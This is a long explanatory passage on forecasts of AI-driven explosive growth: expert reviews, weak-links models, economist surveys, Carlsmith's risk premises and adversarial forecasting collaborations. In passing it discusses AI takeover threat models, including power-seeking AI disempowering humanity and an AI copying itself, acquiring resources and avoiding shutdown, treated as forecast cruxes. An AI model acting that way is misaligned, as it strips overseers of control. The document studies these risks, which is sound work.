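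A higher elasticity changes the result. At 1, spending stays evenly divided and growth stays at 30%. At 2, a tenfold gain gives A 91% of spending and raises growth to about 46%. Vollrath thinks that broad groups of goods have always behaved more like the first example, where the elasticity was 0.5, and the long decline of manufacturing as a share of output supports him. But even in that example, growth never falls below the rate for the slowest good. If AI could raise productivity in B by 30% a year too, growth would stay explosive. So the argument holds only if there is some large category of spending where AI can't raise productivity quickly. Vollrath suggested massages, restaurant meals and exercise classes.

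The demand argument also depends on human customers. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, an AI decides what the factories make, and it has no reason to stop wanting more robots the way a family stops wanting more refrigerators. The argument therefore applies mainly to futures in which people still control the economy, as they do in *Plan A*.

### The other reviewers

Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, doubted whether gross world product was the right thing to measure. It counts the goods people consume, plus the investment needed to produce them. Most of what an AI system uses up, such as electricity and server maintenance, counts only as an intermediate input. Korinek imagines two trading islands. The humans on one sell oil, and the AIs on the other sell services that get better every year. The AIs' economy almost doubles annually, but their services make up only a small part of what the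 humans buy, and the humans pay more and more for energy, so human GDP rises modestly or might even fall. Korinek called a takeoff combined with stagnation in the human economy one of his central scenarios, so a low probability of explosive GDP growth is not evidence against a takeoff.

Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, declined to give a number but called growth of 30% "very unlikely". Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and could do so again. Jones replied that the ratio depends on a guess about the distant past. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same logic would permit growth of 300%. The firm historical fact is that growth rose by about three percentage points. Davidson conceded that this weakened his argument but answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same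 reasoning to rule out growth of 3%.

Jones also listed practical obstacles. Replacing aeroplanes with something far better would mean replacing airports, supply chains and pilots' skills, and the owners and pilots would resist. Self-driving cars don't get anyone across town faster if the roads are full. An AI physicist whose theories need a bigger particle collider has to wait for someone to build it. He also wrote that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive work. That doubt has held up poorly, but it was about whether AI would become capable enough, and his other points don't depend on it.

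Jones and Davidson also disagreed about how much income per person would rise if AI automated half of the economy's tasks and became infinitely productive at them. Jones calculated a rise of only 50%. Davidson assumed an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of two thirds and calculated that income would quadruple. In Davidson's formula, output grows by a factor of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which gives 4 when σ is two thirds, 2 when it is 0.5, and 1.5 when it is about 0.37. A quadrupling would allow about five years of growth at 30%, and a 50% rise about a year and a half. They did not reach agreement on this in their published exchange.

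Jones conceded that 30% growth was more plausible for a limited period, perhaps a decade, than indefinitely. Davidson's definition requires only a little over ten years of such growth, so the two may have disagreed less than "very unlikely" suggests.

Another reviewer, who is not named, spent about seven hours on the report and calculated how long growth could last before people ran out of things to consume. If $4 billion a year is the most anyone could spend, average income would reach that level after 46 years of growth at 30%, or after more than 600 years at 2%. The reviewer found a few decades of explosive growth conceivable.

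| Source | Chance of explosive growth | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | About 30% by 2100, or about 60% given AI that can replace workers | AI restarts the loop between ideas and output |
| Vollrath | About 0% for output and 20% for productivity, given AI that can do all tasks | Spending shifts to whatever improves slowest |
| Benjamin Jones | No number, but "very unlikely" | Bottlenecks in production, research and politics |
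| Korinek | No number | AI could take off while human GDP stagnates |
| Unnamed reviewer | No number, but conceivable for a few decades | People can consume only so much |

These reviews say little about how likely economists in general think explosive growth is. Only Vollrath gave probabilities, and Davidson didn't put the same questions to everyone. Korinek's list asked when to trust models of explosive growth, but not for any probability. (The 2026 survey of economists did put common conditional questions to all its participants.)

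The reviews were more useful for finding objections. Davidson later wrote that they help an author move from worrying that they have missed something to knowing why some experts still disagree. After Korinek's comments, he rewrote the theory to cover any input that an economy can accumulate, not just labour and capital, and made it clearer that all existing growth models may omit something important. Vollrath and Jones did not persuade him to adopt their much lower probabilities.

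### Weak links

Charles Jones (not Benjamin) made a similar argument about production, rather than demand, when he described weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones and Tonetti (2026) formalised the idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, using a model where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. Charles Jones often points out that software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

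Jones and Tonetti accompany their model with a history of automation. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks American businesses had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their machines, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared.

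They simulate the future under two alternative assumptions about AI. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite in about 2060. (An infinite income means that the model has broken down.) Even then, the explosion comes only when machines take over the last few tasks. The paper is a preliminary draft, and they warn that the numbers may change.

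A common reply is that even the fast case assumes too little automation. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on Bayesian Investor, notes that growth in Charles Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. It predicts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. This disagreement is mostly about the premise about AI capabilities, on which a growth economist has no special authority. Jones's expertise is more relevant to what happens while some tasks still need people.

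Working from an earlier draft, Coey (2026) objects to the model's structure in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. It doesn't let AI research speed up AI research in particular, and it has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow quickly while the human workforce grows slowly. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes an alternative model, built by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

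*AI and explosive growth redux*, by the research group Epoch AI, concludes from the group's own model, GATE, that Baumol effects are overrated. But GATE in effect has only one consumer good, so its consumers can't shift their spending to something that improves slowly. The model's design therefore excludes Vollrath's objection. In one of the outside reviews of GATE that Epoch AI publishes, the economist Ben Golub criticises the model for using a single fixed number to describe how human labour and AI complement each other. He expects the relationship to change as AI improves, for example when systems that used to help experienced staff start to supervise or replace them.

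Both camps expect growth to explode once machines can do everything, but they disagree about how long some tasks will still need people. In *AI 2027*, robots in special economic zones do all the work from 2028. Anyone who uses the weak-links argument to challenge this part of the scenario therefore has to name a task in those zones that would still need people, and explain why. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* also points out that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up the risks, because an attacker needs to break only one of them.

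### A probability for every premise

Joe Carlsmith, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, used a different format for a 2021 draft on whether power-seeking AI could lead to catastrophe. He split his argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and acts on its own becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
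| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists each reviewer's probabilities and main objections in a table, with links to the full comments and his responses. This makes it much easier to see where people disagree than it was with Davidson's reviews. Sometimes the disagreement may be spread across several estimates. A reviewer who cut each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by a third would end up below 0.5%, less than a tenth of his total, without disagreeing sharply about any of them.

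The reviewers, who came to the project in various ways, included an academic computer scientist and a software engineer on an AI research team, both anonymous. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it in this format. Readers noticed a lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers and were told that those researchers' reactions had not been the priority. Eli Lifland's review came in 2022, before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. Carlsmith kept adding reviews until October 2023. The last were by superforecasters, generalists with track records of unusually accurate forecasts.

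### An uninvited critique

Davidson and Carlsmith requested the comments they received, but titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, reviewed *AI 2027* without being asked. The physicist had originally planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail. Almost a million people had visited its website by the time titotal examined the code behind its first step, the arrival of superhuman coders, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

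One of the scenario's methods extrapolates the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. The forecasters gave about 40% weight to ordinary exponential growth and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve. That curve starts in 2025 with tasks of 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then

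4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches infinity in less than four years, wherever it starts. Lifland set the threshold for a superhuman coder at tasks that take a person ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, getting there from 15-minute tasks takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. An AI that could only manage 15-nanosecond tasks, which are 60 billion times shorter, would need about 52 doublings, or 45 months, just eight months more. A Reddit user who tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation still got a most likely date in 2026, although the median was 2035.

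titotal found little evidence for choosing this curve, although an odd curve can be a fair approximation over a short period, and the team did switch to another method once the threshold was reached. The team had argued that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this for language models, which have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from. The team also cited faster progress since 2024, but this rested on a few data points and would fit many other curves.

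Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and he agreed with some of it. His updated model, released on 8 June 2025, added a range of uncertainty to the 10% figure. He also agreed to delete the team's argument that a superexponential trend was more likely because companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this pointed the other way, because if the delays have shrunk, release dates make progress look faster than it was. Lifland promised several more changes to the write-up but still disagreed about method. In July, the AI Futures Project published its note with a later median date.

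## Surveys of economists, AI experts and forecasters

A survey can show what economists in general expect, which Davidson's handful of reviews could not. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public the same questions about the US economy. Of the economists, 43 specialise in growth and technological change, 24 work on the economics of AI, and two were included because they are well known. The AI experts work at AI companies or think tanks.

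The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and the institute paid experts $100 an hour. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts it contacted (about 3%) finished, and it later excluded some of them for not meeting its criteria. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited. Reweighting their answers by experience and region made little difference, but reweighting can't show whether the people who declined think differently about AI.

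### Three levels of AI in 2030

The researchers described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories with human assistants and makes useful improvements | Finishes years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all jobs of up to five days | Does any job at least as well as the best freelancer |
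| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept and edit normally | Prize-winning novels, with the contracts negotiated |
| Home robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home as fast as a person | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

These scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if a system is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. The researchers reminded participants that regulation, social norms and the work of fitting AI into a business could all delay its use. An economist could therefore fully accept the rapid scenario and still expect most offices to look much the same in 2030.

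On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The other groups' averages for the rapid scenario ranged from 13% among superforecasters to 18% among the public. These percentages are predictions of which scenario a panel of experts would pick in 2030 as the best match.

### What the economists expect

The table gives the median economist's forecasts. Growth is the yearly average over the five years before each date, and incomes are in 2023 dollars.

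| | Recent figure | 2030 | 2050 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61% | 58.3% | About 59% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income | $81,000 | $84,000 | $93,000 | $87,000 | $100,000 |

Growth of 2.5% is fairly optimistic, though it looks like a forecast that AI will change nothing. Eight of nine forecasts for the late 2020s by governments, banks and other bodies are lower, mostly around 2%. The two that extend to the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6% for that period.

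In the rapid scenario, the share of adults in the labour force falls by seven percentage points by 2050. The fall is about three points even in the slow scenario, mainly because the population is ageing, so the researchers attribute the other four points, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Growth in the rapid scenario would be a little below the 4.1% average of 1951–1973. The richest tenth would hold 80% of American wealth, a share they last held in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

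If progress is rapid, the other groups expect somewhat more growth by 2050 than economists do, with medians of 4% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for AI experts. The groups differ much more over policy. Only 14% of economists support a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public, though 72% of economists and 79% of the public back retraining for displaced workers.

### The distance from a takeoff

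An economy growing at 3.5% a year becomes 19% bigger in five years. At 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, it becomes 3.7 times as big. If it doubles every year, as the robot economy in *AI 2027* does, it becomes 32 times as big. In *Plan A*, every American receives a dividend of $1.6 million in 2035, whereas the median economist expects a typical household to live on $100,000 in 2050, even if AI progresses rapidly. For that rapid scenario, the typical economist's 90th-percentile growth forecast is 7%, so 30% is far outside the range most of them consider likely.

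Part of this distance comes from the growth questions, which cover 2025–2029 and 2045–2049 but leave out the fifteen years between, when many takeoff scenarios have their fastest growth. One economist pointed out that if AI spread through the economy in 2040–2045, growth would be slowing by the late 2040s. Another expected most of AI's effect on the level of output to have happened by then. However, the income forecasts suggest that few economists expected a boom between the two periods. A boom in the 2030s would have left households richer in 2050 than the economists forecast, unless the wealthy had kept nearly all the gains.

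The scenarios also stop well short of superintelligence. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or beat the best people at most work, but people still set the overall direction. Respondents were not asked to suppose that 300,000 copies of a superhuman researcher were improving AI, so the survey can't refute what *AI 2027* infers from that premise.

The medians also don't show the worst outcomes that some participants forecast. The researchers told participants to enter −100% if human economic activity ceased, and a few entered it as their 10th-percentile forecast for 2050. One superforecaster put the chance of human extinction at 40% if AI reaches human-level generality. But the economists' median 10th-percentile forecast for 2050, given rapid progress, was 1% growth, so at least half of them gave a collapse no more than a 10% chance.

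### The reasons they gave

The economists' most common reason for expecting little change was that new technology spreads slowly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. One noted that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electric power. This economist thought AI would spread faster, but that regulation and the need to reorganise firms would still slow it. Others expected trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration and climate change to offset part of the gain from AI. Many also mentioned the time it takes to build power plants, chip factories and data centres.

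Like Korinek, another economist thought GDP would miss much of what AI does, because people don't pay separately for some of it and other services become cheaper. A medical diagnosis that costs a tenth as much as before adds less to measured output, even if patients are better off.

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked at the fifth of participants with the highest growth forecasts for 2030. These participants tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh all these obstacles. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure after such a change, and wondered whether it would include an economy in space.

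Superforecasters relied mainly on past growth rates. This usually works well, but it can't predict a break in the trend. The survey's web page also displayed the historical figures prominently, and the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that this may have pulled everyone's answers towards those figures.

### Pace or effects?

Two people may forecast different growth because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how it will affect the economy. To separate these two sources of disagreement, the researchers divided up the variance of the forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean).

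An invented example shows how this works. Ana and Ben each write ten forecasts of growth, one per slip of paper. Ana thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, so she writes one slip for rapid progress and nine for slower progress. Ben thinks it is 30% likely, so he writes three slips for rapid progress and seven for slower progress. Both expect 2% growth if progress is slower. If it is rapid, Ana expects 3% and Ben expects 7%. The average of all twenty forecasts is 2.8% and their variance is 3.16.

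1. Average the slips for each scenario. The four rapid slips (3, 7, 7 and 7) average 6%, and the other sixteen average 2%.
2. Measure how far each slip is from the average for its own scenario. Only the rapid slips differ, and their squared distances add up to 12. Divided by twenty slips, that gives 0.6, the variance due to disagreement about effects.
3. Replace every slip with its scenario's average, so that Ana and Ben now differ only in how likely they think rapid progress is. Ana's overall forecast becomes 2.4% and Ben's 3.2%. Each is 0.4 from the mean, and 0.4 squared is 0.16, the variance due to disagreement about pace.
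4. The remaining 2.4 comes from uncertainty in each person's own mind about which scenario will happen.

Real forecasters are also unsure about growth within each scenario, which adds to their overall uncertainty. The researchers estimated this added uncertainty from the ranges that participants gave, treating the slow and moderate scenarios as one. Their results for the economists were as follows.

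| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour-force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about pace | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the economists differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy. For growth in 2030, disagreement about these effects accounts for about fifty times as much variance as disagreement about the pace of AI progress. Most of the variance, however, comes from individual uncertainty, since a typical economist is very unsure about growth however AI develops.

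Economists disagree widely about pace, even though it accounts for only a tiny share of the variance in their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. These differences hardly affect the forecasts because the average economist expects growth to be only about a percentage point higher if progress is rapid. Suppose that Ana and Ben still gave rapid progress chances of 10% and 30%, but both expected it to bring 30% growth. They would no longer disagree about its effects, and the variance due to pace would be 7.84, or 49 times as large as before. Among people who think rapid progress would bring explosive growth, differences about pace could therefore account for almost all the disagreement in their forecasts.

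The survey had few such people. For this analysis, the researchers also capped growth at 10% a year so that extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate. The cap makes sense for describing a typical economist's view, but it removes most of the difference between fast growth and a takeoff.

### Cunningham's opposing view

The survey's result contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who has worked at OpenAI and argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Published models offer the clearest evidence for his view. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, from 0.07 percentage points in a paper by Daron Acemoglu to 18 in one by Korinek and Suh and 30 in Epoch AI's GATE model. Acemoglu assumes that AI affects only 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh assume that it can do all of them within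 twenty. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also contrasts Acemoglu with Korinek, and its first explanation is that they disagree about which jobs AI can automate.

Even so, Acemoglu's 4.6% is partly an economic estimate. He assumes that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that automating 23% of those would be profitable within a decade. A model's output may also differ from what its makers expect. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he doesn't personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years.

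Models are better for working out what follows from an assumption than for finding out how many economists hold it. Korinek, Jones and colleagues took the modelling approach in 2026, with economists working through modest, substantial and extreme change. Because each published model makes its own assumptions about AI's abilities, comparing models will tend to trace disagreement back to those assumptions. The survey asked everyone to assume the same abilities and still found wide disagreement, which is stronger evidence about why the participating economists disagree. It provides less evidence about the gap between them and people at AI companies who expect a takeoff.

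Cunningham (2026) argues in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft published after the survey, that the economists' answers don't fit the scenario they were given. Cunningham imagines 100 million AI workers that can each do anything a person can, and whose number doubles every year. In a standard growth model where labour earns two thirds of income, doubling the workforce raises output by about 59% (a factor of 2^(2/3)), even with no new machines, though Cunningham gives the increase as a third. Investment then adds machines, and output soon doubles every year until land, energy or minerals run short.

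Slow diffusion would delay this growth but not prevent it. Suppose the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between its actual and potential output each year, so that a fixed gap would take 20 years to halve. If potential output doubles every year, it reaches 32 times its starting level after five years. Cunningham calculates that actual output would by then be well above twice its starting level and close to doubling every year. This is a good answer to the economists who cited electricity, because electricity's potential didn't double every year while factories were installing it.

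However, the calculation only holds if AI can do every task. Cunningham thinks the rapid scenario comes close to that, but its wording is "most cognitive and physical tasks". An economist who believes in weak links can accept the scenario and still expect the remaining tasks to hold growth back. So Cunningham and the economists may agree about how full automation would affect growth but disagree about whether the scenario describes full automation.

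Cunningham also objects to the economists' ranges. The low end rises from 0.4% to 1% growth in 2050 when progress is rapid. It should fall if, as some people had suggested, the medians are modest because powerful AI might either raise output or wreck the economy. The economists' combined forecasts are more spread out in the rapid scenario, with a standard deviation for 2030 about a third larger than in their overall forecasts, but the typical economist added more probability to high growth than to disaster.

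### Did they suppose the scenario was true?

A conditional forecast is useful only if forecasters accept the condition. Someone who thinks the rapid scenario is impossible may forecast for a milder one without saying so. The Forecasting Research Institute found some of this in participants' written reasons. Those who departed from the scenario's wording usually assumed that AI would be better at mental work, and robots worse, than the scenario describes. The researchers think these departures were too similar to explain much of the disagreement between participants, but they accept that some of the apparent disagreement about AI's effects may really be about its abilities. If many participants imagined weak robots, the panel's growth forecast is too low for the scenario as written, even if its members agree closely.

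Several forecasts are hard to reconcile with the rapid scenario, in which no human freelancer can outperform AI at software and AI has also overtaken people in customer service, paralegal work and bookkeeping. Yet the median economist expects white-collar jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, almost the same share as today, and unemployment to be 6%. Economists may expect firms to adopt AI slowly. They thought it would assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030, even after rapid progress, though with 62% by 2050. Or they may not have considered that, by 2050, cheap AI bookkeepers would have been available for twenty years.

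At least one economist clearly accepted the rapid scenario as a premise despite doubting it. This person thought language models would never reach that level, but treated it as a minimum for what AI could do. The same economist wrote that the state of AI in 2030 would have little bearing on AI in 2050, and another expected all three scenarios to reach the same abilities by then. People who think this way should forecast similar growth in 2050 under slow and rapid progress, however powerful they expect AI to be, so the difference between their forecasts understates the effect they expect from AI. This can't explain why the forecasts are modest, though, because the median economist expects growth of only 2% in 2050 if progress is slow.

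In a future survey, researchers could specify AI's abilities in 2040 as well as 2030, and ask about adoption before growth. They could then tell whether an economist who forecast low growth had doubts about the robots themselves, their adoption or the value of what they produce.

The blog post *Groupthink*, which a linguist wrote with AI help, complains that the public had to imagine what a panel of experts would think before they could give a probability. For the questions about pace, that objection is fair. The post also asks how the economists can expect median incomes to rise while workers' share of output falls. Both can happen if output grows enough. In the rapid scenario, the economists' growth forecasts make the economy about 2.3 times its 2025 size by 2050, while labour's share drops from 55% to 45%. Total pay would still be about 1.9 times as high, which leaves plenty of room for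 a typical household's income to rise by a quarter.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. Its February 2026 wave repeated some of the same questions with 231 experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public. The table shows each group's median answers and the range that contains the middle half of its growth forecasts.

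| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Growth in 2050 if rapid | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 4.0% | 3.1–5.6% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 23% | 6.0% | 3.7–11.1% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.5% | 3.8–10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 3.4% | 2.5–5.1% |
| Public | 20% | 5.0% | 3.5–7.8% |

The median economist in the earlier survey gave rapid progress a 10% chance, half the panel's median. The difference may reflect the different people recruited, or the several more months of AI progress before the later survey. The economists' growth forecasts differed much less. Their median forecast for 2030, given rapid progress, was 3.3% in the earlier survey and 3% in the panel.

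AI experts expect faster growth than economists, but the spread among AI experts is wider than the gaps between groups. The highest and lowest group medians are 2.6 percentage points apart, while the middle half of AI experts covers more than seven points. A quarter of AI experts expect growth of at least 11%, and another quarter expect 3.7% or less, which is below the economists' median. Computer scientists are also divided about work. Their median forecast is that half of adults will be in the labour force in 2050 if progress is rapid, but a quarter of them say 30% or less. If a review invited one economist and one AI expert, the economist could easily be the one predicting faster growth.

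## Adversarial collaborations between people who disagree

An adversarial collaboration can test whether a long conversation with an opponent changes people's minds, which a survey can't. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about existential risk. They mainly disputed whether AI will kill nearly everyone, as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*, but they also argued about robots, weapons, growth and regulation.

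### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning.

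In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, both of which were too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the groups about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, so their near-term accuracy doesn't show which group to believe about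 2100.

Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments about human extinction from AI before, and had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant complained that nobody seemed to have much expertise in machine learning, and another said that team discussion faded over the months.

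### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, partly to test these complaints, and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They chose eleven "sceptics" from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

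The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls, both people had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute.

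The preparation focused mainly on the sceptics, who had a reading list on AI risk and three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British research agency. This addressed the complaint that superforecasters had never heard the case for concern properly, but did less to test whether the concerned group had spent too long among people who agreed with them.

The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, although the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The median concerned participant's forecast fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six credited the reaction of politicians and the public to GPT-4, which had come out just before the project began. Only one cited what seems to be an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.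 There was no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the discussions, so we can't tell how much the discussions contributed.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. Both sides' lists included, for example, the sceptics' arguments that killing everyone would be very hard, that many things would have to go wrong first, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. Listing an opponent's arguments doesn't require much understanding, though, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding might take longer.

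### Measuring what a crux is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. Almost all the questions would have an answer by 2030. For each, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

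They used two measures. The *value of information* is how much one person should expect the answer to move their own forecast. Call the crux C and the catastrophe U. Then

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

where D measures the distance between a new forecast p and an old forecast q, with logarithms to base 10:

D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

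Rosenberg and colleagues invent a forecaster called Alice, who gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks it 35% likely that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if that happens she will raise her forecast to 28%. For her numbers to fit together, she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is 20. The calculation is then:

1. The move from 20% to 28% has a distance of 0.00797.
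2. The move from 20% to 15.7% has a distance of 0.00266.
3. Weighted by 35% and 65%, they average 0.0045.

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice on the same scale, so this crux is worth about 2% of the most she could learn. It would have ranked among the concerned group's better questions.

The researchers chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Under the formula, though, the second change still scores about nine times as high as the first. It therefore makes more sense to compare the camps using shares of each person's maximum score, which is only about 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%.

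The *value of discrimination* is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. With a and b as their forecasts, the gap is

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

and the value of discrimination is the gap now minus the average gap after the answer arrives. To weight the two possible answers, the researchers combine the pair's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

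In their example from the project, Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group (both aliases), considered whether METR or a similar evaluation group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

| | Blake | Yael | Difference | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the finding happens | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points | 0.493 |
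| Catastrophe if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points | 0.696 |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points | 0.401 |

Their combined probability for the finding is about 22%. The average gap afterwards is 0.22 × 0.696 + 0.78 × 0.401, or about 0.466, a little over 5% smaller than 0.493. Rosenberg and colleagues take 5.35% off the original difference of 22.7 percentage points to get 21.48. Averaging the two differences directly gives about 21.7, a fall of one point.

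That one point comes entirely from Blake and Yael's disagreement about the crux itself. Yael's forecast of 22.9% is already the average of 30.5% and 19.4%, weighted by the 31.5% chance Yael gives the finding, so Yael doesn't expect to move in either direction. Blake thinks the finding is less likely and therefore expects Yael's forecast to fall. If they agreed on its probability, the difference between their forecasts would not change on average, and G would stay the same or grow. This holds for any two people whose forecasts are consistent. A question can be expected to bring their forecasts closer only if they disagree about its answer, so someone looking for such questions should start with near-term events to which the two sides give very different odds.

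Resolving a question that two people disagree on won't necessarily bring their forecasts closer together. Riley, who was concerned about AI risk, gave a 20% chance that at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates by 2030. If they did, Riley's own forecast would fall from 30% to 15%. Claire, a sceptic, gave such a change by the researchers a 1% chance and wouldn't have revised any forecast in response. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, in which case Riley's forecast would rise to 33.8%, further from Claire's.

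### Which questions ranked highest

The table shows some of the strongest cruxes for each camp. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row aren't always consistent with each other. The last column is the value of information as a share of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Camp | Chance of the event | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
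| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in theory | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.5% |
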